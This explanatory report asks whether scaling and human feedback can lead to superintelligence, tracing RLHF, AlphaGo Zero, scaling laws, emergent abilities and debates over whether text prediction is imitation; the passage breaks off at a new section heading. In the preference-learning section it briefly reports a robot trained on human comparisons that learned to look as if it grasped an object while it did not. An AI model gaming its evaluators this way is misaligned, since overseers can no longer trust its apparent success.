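# Whether scaling and human feedback alone lead toward superintelligence

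## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The people who build and study them disagree about whether this method can lead to superintelligence, which roughly means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers expect more of what has already worked to be enough: bigger models, more text, more computing power and more feedback between people and machines. Others expect progress from this approach to level off at or below human level, or think it got as far as it did only because researchers kept adding other methods.

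Scaling means training or running a model with more computing power, data or parameters while keeping the method the same. The optimistic view is that scaling and human feedback lead to superintelligence in three steps. In the simulation step, scaling makes a model better at producing the text a person would have written. In the reasoning step, feedback turns this imitation into an ability to work through problems as people do. In the superintelligence step, more scaling and feedback make the model more capable than the people it first imitated.

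One can accept some of these steps without accepting the others. A model might simulate people very well but never reason, or it might reason as well as a good graduate student and never improve beyond that. It might also surpass people without ever reasoning the way they do, in which case the superintelligence step would be true and the reasoning step false.

### One question on its way through training

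In 2022, OpenAI demonstrated a new model by asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences.

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure, called the architecture, for combining them with input text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model produces a string of unrelated word fragments. During pretraining, the model works through a vast quantity of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the word that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. This happens many billions of times. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes.

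Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss on a word is 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100, and 0.7 if the probability was 1 in 2.

GPT-3 at this stage may well not answer the moon request. In the example that Linköping University (2024) reproduces in its course slides, the model instead continues with more requests, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a good prediction, because a line like the moon request plausibly comes from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's research on making models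 do what people intend, distinguished predicting the next word from doing the task a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper behind the new model, InstructGPT, starts from the observation that making models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent.

OpenAI next fine-tuned GPT-3. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of material. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that people first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from a reward model, a second program that OpenAI had trained on people's rankings to predict which answer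 they would prefer. Because the scores were based on people's rankings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise the expected reward, E[R(q, a)], for a question q and an answer a that the model itself generates. Suppose the model writes four explanations of the moon landing, which score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard update, which weights each answer by how far its score falls above or below a baseline such as this average. The best answer gets +0.4 and the worst gets −0.3. The model's parameters then shift to make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, without anyone explaining what made the best one good.

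After this, the model answers the question. It writes that people went to the moon, took pictures, and sent them back so that everybody could see.

OpenAI described feedback training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and the training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Yet OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. By that measure, a little feedback improved the answers more than a large increase in scale did. But raters can come to like a model's answers much more without the model being able to solve any problem it could not solve before.

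The score can also come from a program instead of people's preferences. A program can compare the answer to a multiplication with the known result, or run code to see whether it works, though it cannot mark the moon answer right or wrong. Researchers call such signals verifiable rewards, and Yang and colleagues credit them with substantial improvements in mathematics and programming. Post-training is the term for all of this later work, from fine-tuning on demonstrations to reinforcement learning. By early 2026, developers were increasingly looking to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

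### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine as one would a child is much older than language models. Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult mind directly. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes them more likely to recur. These definitions still fit reinforcement learning. He had built a small machine of this kind and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

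Turing did not think reward and punishment could do the job alone. If they are the teacher's only means of communication, he argued, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows. So the machine also needs other, "unemotional" channels. Pretraining gives a language model something like such a channel, since a page of text carries far more information than a thumbs-up. This makes the division of labour at OpenAI look less surprising. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. That is the end of the reasoning step, and in that passage he did not go on to the next one.

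### How high the bar for superintelligence is

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected it to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He also thought it should handle ordinary language well, so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. A loop in which people learn from a machine and then give it better feedback is reciprocal feedback. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this the intelligence explosion. Its mechanism differs from the one in the scaling claim, because a better design is a new method.

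In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outclasses even the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Later writers mostly repeat his 2014 wording, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

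*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and give it the problem.

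The same system can meet some of these definitions and not others. A system might far outperform every living person at every intellectual task, while ten thousand engineers working for a decade would still design a better new generation of chips. It would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence and Bostrom's 1998 wording, but not Genewein and colleagues' definition of an ASI. Whether it meets Bostrom's 2014 wording depends on whether "human performance" means one person's performance or everyone's combined.

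Taken literally, Good's "all" also makes his definition impossible to meet. No machine can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, therefore requires only that a superintelligence be either far better than people or as good as it is possible to be. The phrase "virtually all" is partly meant to avoid the same problem.

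Another case is a million copies of a model that is exactly as good as a human expert in every field. No single copy meets anyone's definition of superintelligence, though Genewein and colleagues remark that it could arguably be called a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. The million together might well qualify as an ASI, since Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances. In 1998, Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had included collective superintelligence.

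All of these definitions exclude a system that is superhuman in only one field. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, therefore do not qualify. For the rest of this report, it is safest to define superintelligence as far exceeding the best people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all intellectual tasks, and to ask whether each result supports the comparison with individuals or the one with organisations.

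### What "alone" leaves out

The word "alone" is also ambiguous. On the narrow reading, more scale and people's own judgements are enough, with no other training signal and no new method. The broad reading also allows any other feedback that people set up, including automatic checks and AI judges. Most of the disagreement about particular results comes from people using different readings.

| What trains or changes the model | What settles whether an answer was good | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
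|---|---|---|---|
| A person rates each answer | The rater | Inside | Inside |
| A person writes a test that a computer runs | The test | Outside | Inside |
| An AI judge scores each answer | Another model, usually with standards that people supplied | Outside | Inside |
| Self-play: the model competes against copies of itself | The rules of the game | Outside | Inside, with some strain |
| A new architecture | Does not apply | Outside | Outside |

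The written test is the most debatable entry. Yang and colleagues sort training methods on a five-level ladder by how much people must keep supplying. They put a test written for a single task on the bottom level, L0, together with the human rating, because people must write a new test for every new task. That is fair if the question is about labour, but for superintelligence it also matters what each method can reward. A rater can reward only what he recognises as good. Somebody who writes a test for a sorting program may have no idea how to write a fast one, yet the test can still pick out programs better than any he could have written, or even understood. If learning from human judgement limits how capable a model can become, training on tests might take it past that limit.

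The distinction between human feedback and feedback from an AI judge is slight. RLHF itself relies on a reward model, so the narrow reading has to allow a program that only predicts people's ratings, or it would exclude RLHF. A judge that applies a written standard to cases nobody has rated is a step further from human feedback. Yang and colleagues place both on the same level, L1, because people supply the standards in both cases.

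Self-play is also hard to fit under the broad reading. People wrote the rules of Go, but the model learns from games it plays against itself. At L3, systems also invent their own tasks. At L4, which is still an ideal, the feedback, the tasks and the model all develop together, while people remain responsible for goals, safety limits and oversight. If the broad reading includes all of these systems, "human feedback" means little more than that a person started the program.

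A new architecture falls outside both readings. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a past example. Yuan and Chua (2026) argue in *Situation Perception* that superintelligence needs the ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, which current language models lack. They think this requires long-term compressed memory and active learning, among other things. If they are right, and scaling alone does not produce that ability, both readings are false. Smaller inventions are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in training efficiency to many incremental changes, with a smaller part played by breakthroughs like the transformer. Each change seems too small to count as a new method, but a decade of them together might count as one.

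### What would count as evidence

The simulation step is the easiest to test. If it is right, the pretraining loss should fall as models grow, and people should find it harder to tell a model's text from a person's. Fortune (2022) described GPT-3's longer passages as often indistinguishable from human writing. Neither kind of evidence shows what process produces the text.

The reasoning step concerns how a model reaches its answers. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both find that 17 times 24 is 408, but they use different methods. High scores on hard problems therefore show human-level reasoning at most. Human-like reasoning needs other evidence, such as models making mistakes where people do, or the working a model writes down really determining its answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that refines its answer through its own intermediate outputs is already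 doing a limited part of what people do when they reason, so simulation and reasoning are not opposites. Accepting this argument would shorten the step considerably, but it would still have to be shown that feedback made the difference. One check is to give a model that has been pretrained but not trained on feedback many attempts at the same problem. If some of its solutions are correct, feedback may have made an existing ability reliable without creating it.

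Evidence for the superintelligence step must show results beyond the best people in many fields, and beyond whole organisations for the higher bar. It must also show that scaling and human feedback caused those results. A mathematics record set by a model that trained against a proof checker supports the broad reading at best. Scaling is also only one of four pathways from AGI to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, alongside new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents and AI that improves AI, and they expect that several may run at once. Testing the effect of scale would require comparing the same method at different sizes, while testing the effect of human judgement would require comparing models of the same size with and without it.

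## Learning from human games and human preferences, 2016–2019

In 2017, DeepMind trained two neural networks of the same design to play Go. One learned from records of human games, and the other never saw any. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, from the years before large language models, of whether a machine that learns by imitating people stays at their level. Both networks were developed from AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

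### AlphaGo's two stages of training

A Go position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can work through every continuation. A program has to guess which moves to consider and who is winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo first learned to choose moves by imitating people. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to give a high probability to the move the human player had made. Language models are pretrained in the same way to predict the next word of a text. The network chose the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. Small gains in accuracy brought large gains in playing strength, and bigger networks were more accurate, so scaling up imitation worked well up to this point.

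In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

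The finished program did look ahead, using one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The network trained to imitate humans was a weaker player than the self-play network but better at suggesting moves. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training settles on a single best one. Self-play was better for training the network that estimated the winner. An estimator trained on human games memorised their results and did badly on new positions, while one trained on 30 million self-play games did about equally well on new positions and those it had trained on. AlphaGo's strength therefore came from both imitation and self-play. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who heads DeepMind, points to move 37 of the second game against Lee as a sign that the program had gone beyond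 mimicking experts. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero began with random parameters and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a single network that produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the winner. Before every move, the program explored 1,600 continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. This search produced a second set of probabilities, π, which were usually much better than the network's first guess. At the end of the game the rules gave the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Training then reduced

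(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when its first guess differed from the result of the search. A better first guess makes the next search better, and that search gives the network something better to learn from.

The comparison network had the same design and nearly the same training formula, with the human player's move in place of π. Both networks therefore learned by imitation, but one copied a fixed set of human moves, while the other copied the results of a search that kept improving.

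After three days, the human-trained network predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions and the self-play network in 49.0%, but the self-play program had overtaken the human-trained one in playing strength within the first 24 hours. The paper also describes the human-trained network as better at predicting who won professional games, but the errors it lists, 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for self-play, would make the self-play network better.

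This does not show that imitation could never have caught up, because the human games were played by amateurs and were far fewer. The earlier AlphaGo used 100,000 human games, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Silver and colleagues wrote only that human data "may impose a ceiling".

They also rated the successive programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

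| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating | Match results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start with | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training; a larger version beat Master 89–11 after 40 days |
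| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 | No match |

The 100–0 score exaggerates what dropping the human games achieved, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design added about 600 Elo points each. Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-made features. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it had already won 60 games in a row against the best human players. Starting from human games had not kept it at human level, because its later training rewarded winning, whether or not a person would have approved of the moves. Language models also start from human material, so Master is a closer precedent for them than AlphaGo Zero.

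AlphaGo Zero still relied on scale, though it learned without human games. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Compute during play mattered too. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 Elo points, to slightly below that of the version that beat Fan Hui.

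AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later tended to play variations that professionals did not know. But it learned to handle "ladders" only late in training, although beginners learn this capturing pattern very early. In this one game, a machine surpassed people without first going through anything much like human reasoning. Players have since studied such programs closely. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat one called KataGo 2–1, though he started each game two stones ahead.

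### Why Go is a special case

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than human expertise can. That seems a fair conclusion about Go, but Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well.

The rules of Go determine exactly what the board looks like after any move, so a program can simulate a line of play. Each trial takes very little computing, which is how millions of games fit into three days. The winner of a finished game is also beyond dispute, although AlphaGo Zero's designers had to train it with a special scoring rule because the usual ones are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. A program writing a history of the Korean War has no comparable rules for predicting how a reader will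 take a given sentence or for deciding whether the finished book is good.

Credit for a reward is also harder to assign in text than in Go. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better target for every move. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning for language models, which must identify which of more than 100,000 word fragments earned the reward.

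The method carried over to other board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours each, given only the rules. But it needed a separate network for each game. A network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so only the training method was general. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped to apply similar techniques to "other structured problems", such as protein folding. The restriction to structured problems is important. Hassabis has since added a second qualification, that AlphaGo only found new strategies within Go, whereas true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go.

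### Learning from comparisons

Most tasks that people want machines to do don't come with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and propose learning the score from people's judgments. People only have to recognise when the task is going well, not demonstrate it, so in principle they can train a machine to do something they could never do themselves.

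Three processes run at the same time. A program, the agent, acts in a simulated world. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The choices train a reward model, whose scores the agent learns to raise. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

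If the reward model gives two clips of the agent's behavior rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. Elo ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The reward model makes the method practical because it can score everything the agent does after people have looked at less than 1% of it.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while it practiced for about 70 hours in simulation, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly, and the robot learned to flip from that too, but less elegantly.

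On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The seven Atari video games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. But Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that it reached superhuman results in the racing game Enduro. An agent that tries moves at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the ordinary score. The human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and they could see which clip showed more of it without being great drivers themselves.

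Enduro is evidence that people can train a machine to do better than they can, because they can recognise performance well above their own. Their ability to recognise good performance still limits the method. OpenAI wrote that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and gave the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a successful grip from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

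A different failure occurred in the table-tennis game Pong when all the feedback came at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally forever. The judge made no mistakes, because the choices came from a program that knew the true score. But the reward model had not been trained on the situations that the agent later got into. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue as the agent learns. That fixes the endless rally, but more feedback from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the robot's trick, which could be corrected only by giving the judge a better view.

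### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He reasoned that the available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build human knowledge into it. Over a slightly longer period, however, the falling price of computing makes far more of it available, and the hand-built knowledge gets in the way of using it.

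Chess is his first example. Researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced programs built to look for edges and simple shapes.

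Sutton's evidence is a pattern in four fields that he picked himself, and he does not look for cases where built-in knowledge kept its advantage. The winning systems also had some knowledge built in. He notes that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. AlphaGo Zero's designers built in the grid of the board and the fact that rotating it doesn't change the game. The lesson is therefore easier to defend as advice to build in less knowledge than as a rule against building in any.

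Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" partly supports scaling language models. A language model learns grammar from text, without anyone programming it in, by a general method that can use more compute. Sutton's speech recognition example includes systems that learn from huge training sets of human speech. He objects to researchers building in knowledge by hand, so his examples don't rule out learning from what people have written.

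But Sutton also wants machines that "can discover like we can", rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. A model that only predicts human text is much closer to the latter. He expects two techniques to scale without limit, search and learning, and imitation alone uses only learning. In AlphaGo Zero, search supplied the better moves that the network learned from. Sutton later became a critic of language models.

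The essay's argument is even stronger against the narrow reading, in which people's own judgements are the only feedback. The backflip fits the essay's lesson, since a learned reward worked better than a handwritten one. But it required human time, which does not get cheaper as computers do. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage.

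## Scaling laws and whether text prediction is more than imitation, 2020–2022

Sutton's essay advised researchers to rely on methods that can use more computing power, but it gave no way to work out how much a given increase would help. Within a year, researchers at OpenAI had a formula for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. With ample data, a model with N parameters had a loss of about

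L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

A curve of this form is a power law, meaning that every doubling of N cuts the loss by the same percentage, here about 5%. The loss also followed power laws in data and compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore train some small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

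### How to spend the compute

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, over 100 billion more than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. They attributed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would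 have been with a schedule made for a shorter run. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using about as much compute as Gopher. It beat Gopher on almost every task they tried.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly how a person will finish every sentence. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

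These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. The published fit implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The new fit is consistent with 20. Its constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

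The table applies both versions to Gopher, to Chinchilla and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Penalty for size, corrected constants | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Penalty for data, corrected constants | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
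| Loss, corrected constants | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the imaginary model would take 100 times as much as Chinchilla. The loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.89, which raises the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token from about 13.9% to 15.2%. That gain per token is small for so much extra compute, but the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the larger model would assign a typical 100-token paragraph more than 6,000 times the probability that Chinchilla did.

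The formula is less reliable for predictions far into the future. The two estimates of E differ by 0.13, more than the entire fall from 1.97 to 1.89. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the formula was fitted to small training runs and used to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Its predictions got worse as the gap widened. The formula also treats D as given and doesn't address whether people have written enough text to keep raising it.

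### What a lower loss buys

The formula predicts a model's loss but not how well it will do at arithmetic or on law exams. People could therefore know the next model's loss fairly well in advance and still be quite wrong about what it could do. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses that differ by only 0.03. Yet on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, while guessing would score 25%. Chinchilla still did slightly worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic. On average, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted that the best model would reach 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

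GPT-3 was the first big bet that a language model's abilities would improve as its loss fell. It was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Given a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, it would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. The writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks generalise better and acquire new abilities when given more data and compute, and that GPT-3 showed no sign of the diminishing returns many people had expected. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that most readers had at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing because so much compute had produced only moderate gains on benchmarks.

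Some doubters accepted the scaling curves but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist expected people to make wonderful things with bigger models, but did not expect the models to be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. nostalgebraist expected them to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but thought little would result from that improvement. The forecast was about larger models of the same kind, so the later success of models trained on checkable answers does not straightforwardly refute it.

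### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored far above it. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

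The most telling example for advocates of scaling is the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same basic kind as GPT-3, and it beat chance without the new method that people had thought necessary.

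Wei and colleagues saw that the scoring method could make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right half the time, the whole number will be right only 3% of the time. If larger models get 70% and then 90% of digits right, the share of correct numbers rises to 17% and then 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this effect explains most reported jumps. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a gradual rise.

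Their explanation is convincing for arithmetic but does not seem to cover every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss dropped below a certain value, even on a continuous score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports another kind of jump. When researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually even though no single run does.

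This dispute has limited bearing on the scaling claim, because both sides agree that larger models could do things that smaller ones could not. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster with a fine enough measure can predict when an ability will appear. But the forecaster has to know what to measure, and nobody has a fine-grained score for abilities such as making an important scientific discovery. A falling loss therefore supports the simulation step directly, but it supports the later steps only to the extent that predicting text requires more than imitation.

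### The octopus, the parrot and the actor

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out useful advice.

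Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends to bring about. They conclude that a system that has only seen language cannot learn that relation. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the costs and biases of large models. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together bits of text according to how often those bits go together, "without any reference to meaning".

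The octopus argument is partly about the definition of "meaning", which no experiment can settle. But it also contains a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to work out something new about the world. The argument's weak point is its assumption that word patterns contain too little about bears and sticks to reason with. That may well be true of two islanders' small talk, but training text that covers a large part of everything people have written includes descriptions of weapons, animals and what happened when people used weapons against animals.

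A different description of the same models became popular in 2022. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many different characters. It continues an interview with a physicist as the physicist, and an angry forum thread as an angry forum user. The characters have goals and opinions, but the simulator need not share them, much as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the people they govern. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with what early AI safety researchers had in mind, such as an agent that pursues a built-in goal on its own.

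*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a case where a chatbot writes just what a human player would write, but through a process unlike the human one. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and plays twenty questions with it. At the end the chatbot reveals the object. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person would have chosen an object at the start, whereas the model had only narrowed down a range of possible characters, each with an object in mind.

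Under the simulator view, a text predictor could be capable of much more than under the parrot view. A model can simulate a physicist well for one sentence by knowing the right phrases, but to simulate one through a new calculation, it must get the calculation right. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors too, at one level of description, because the brain learns by predicting what the senses will deliver next. Since nobody concludes from this that people cannot think, the comparison is a fair reply to arguments based on the training objective alone. It doesn't establish what a particular network has learned, which researchers can check by examining the network's internals.

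### Othello and the streets of New York

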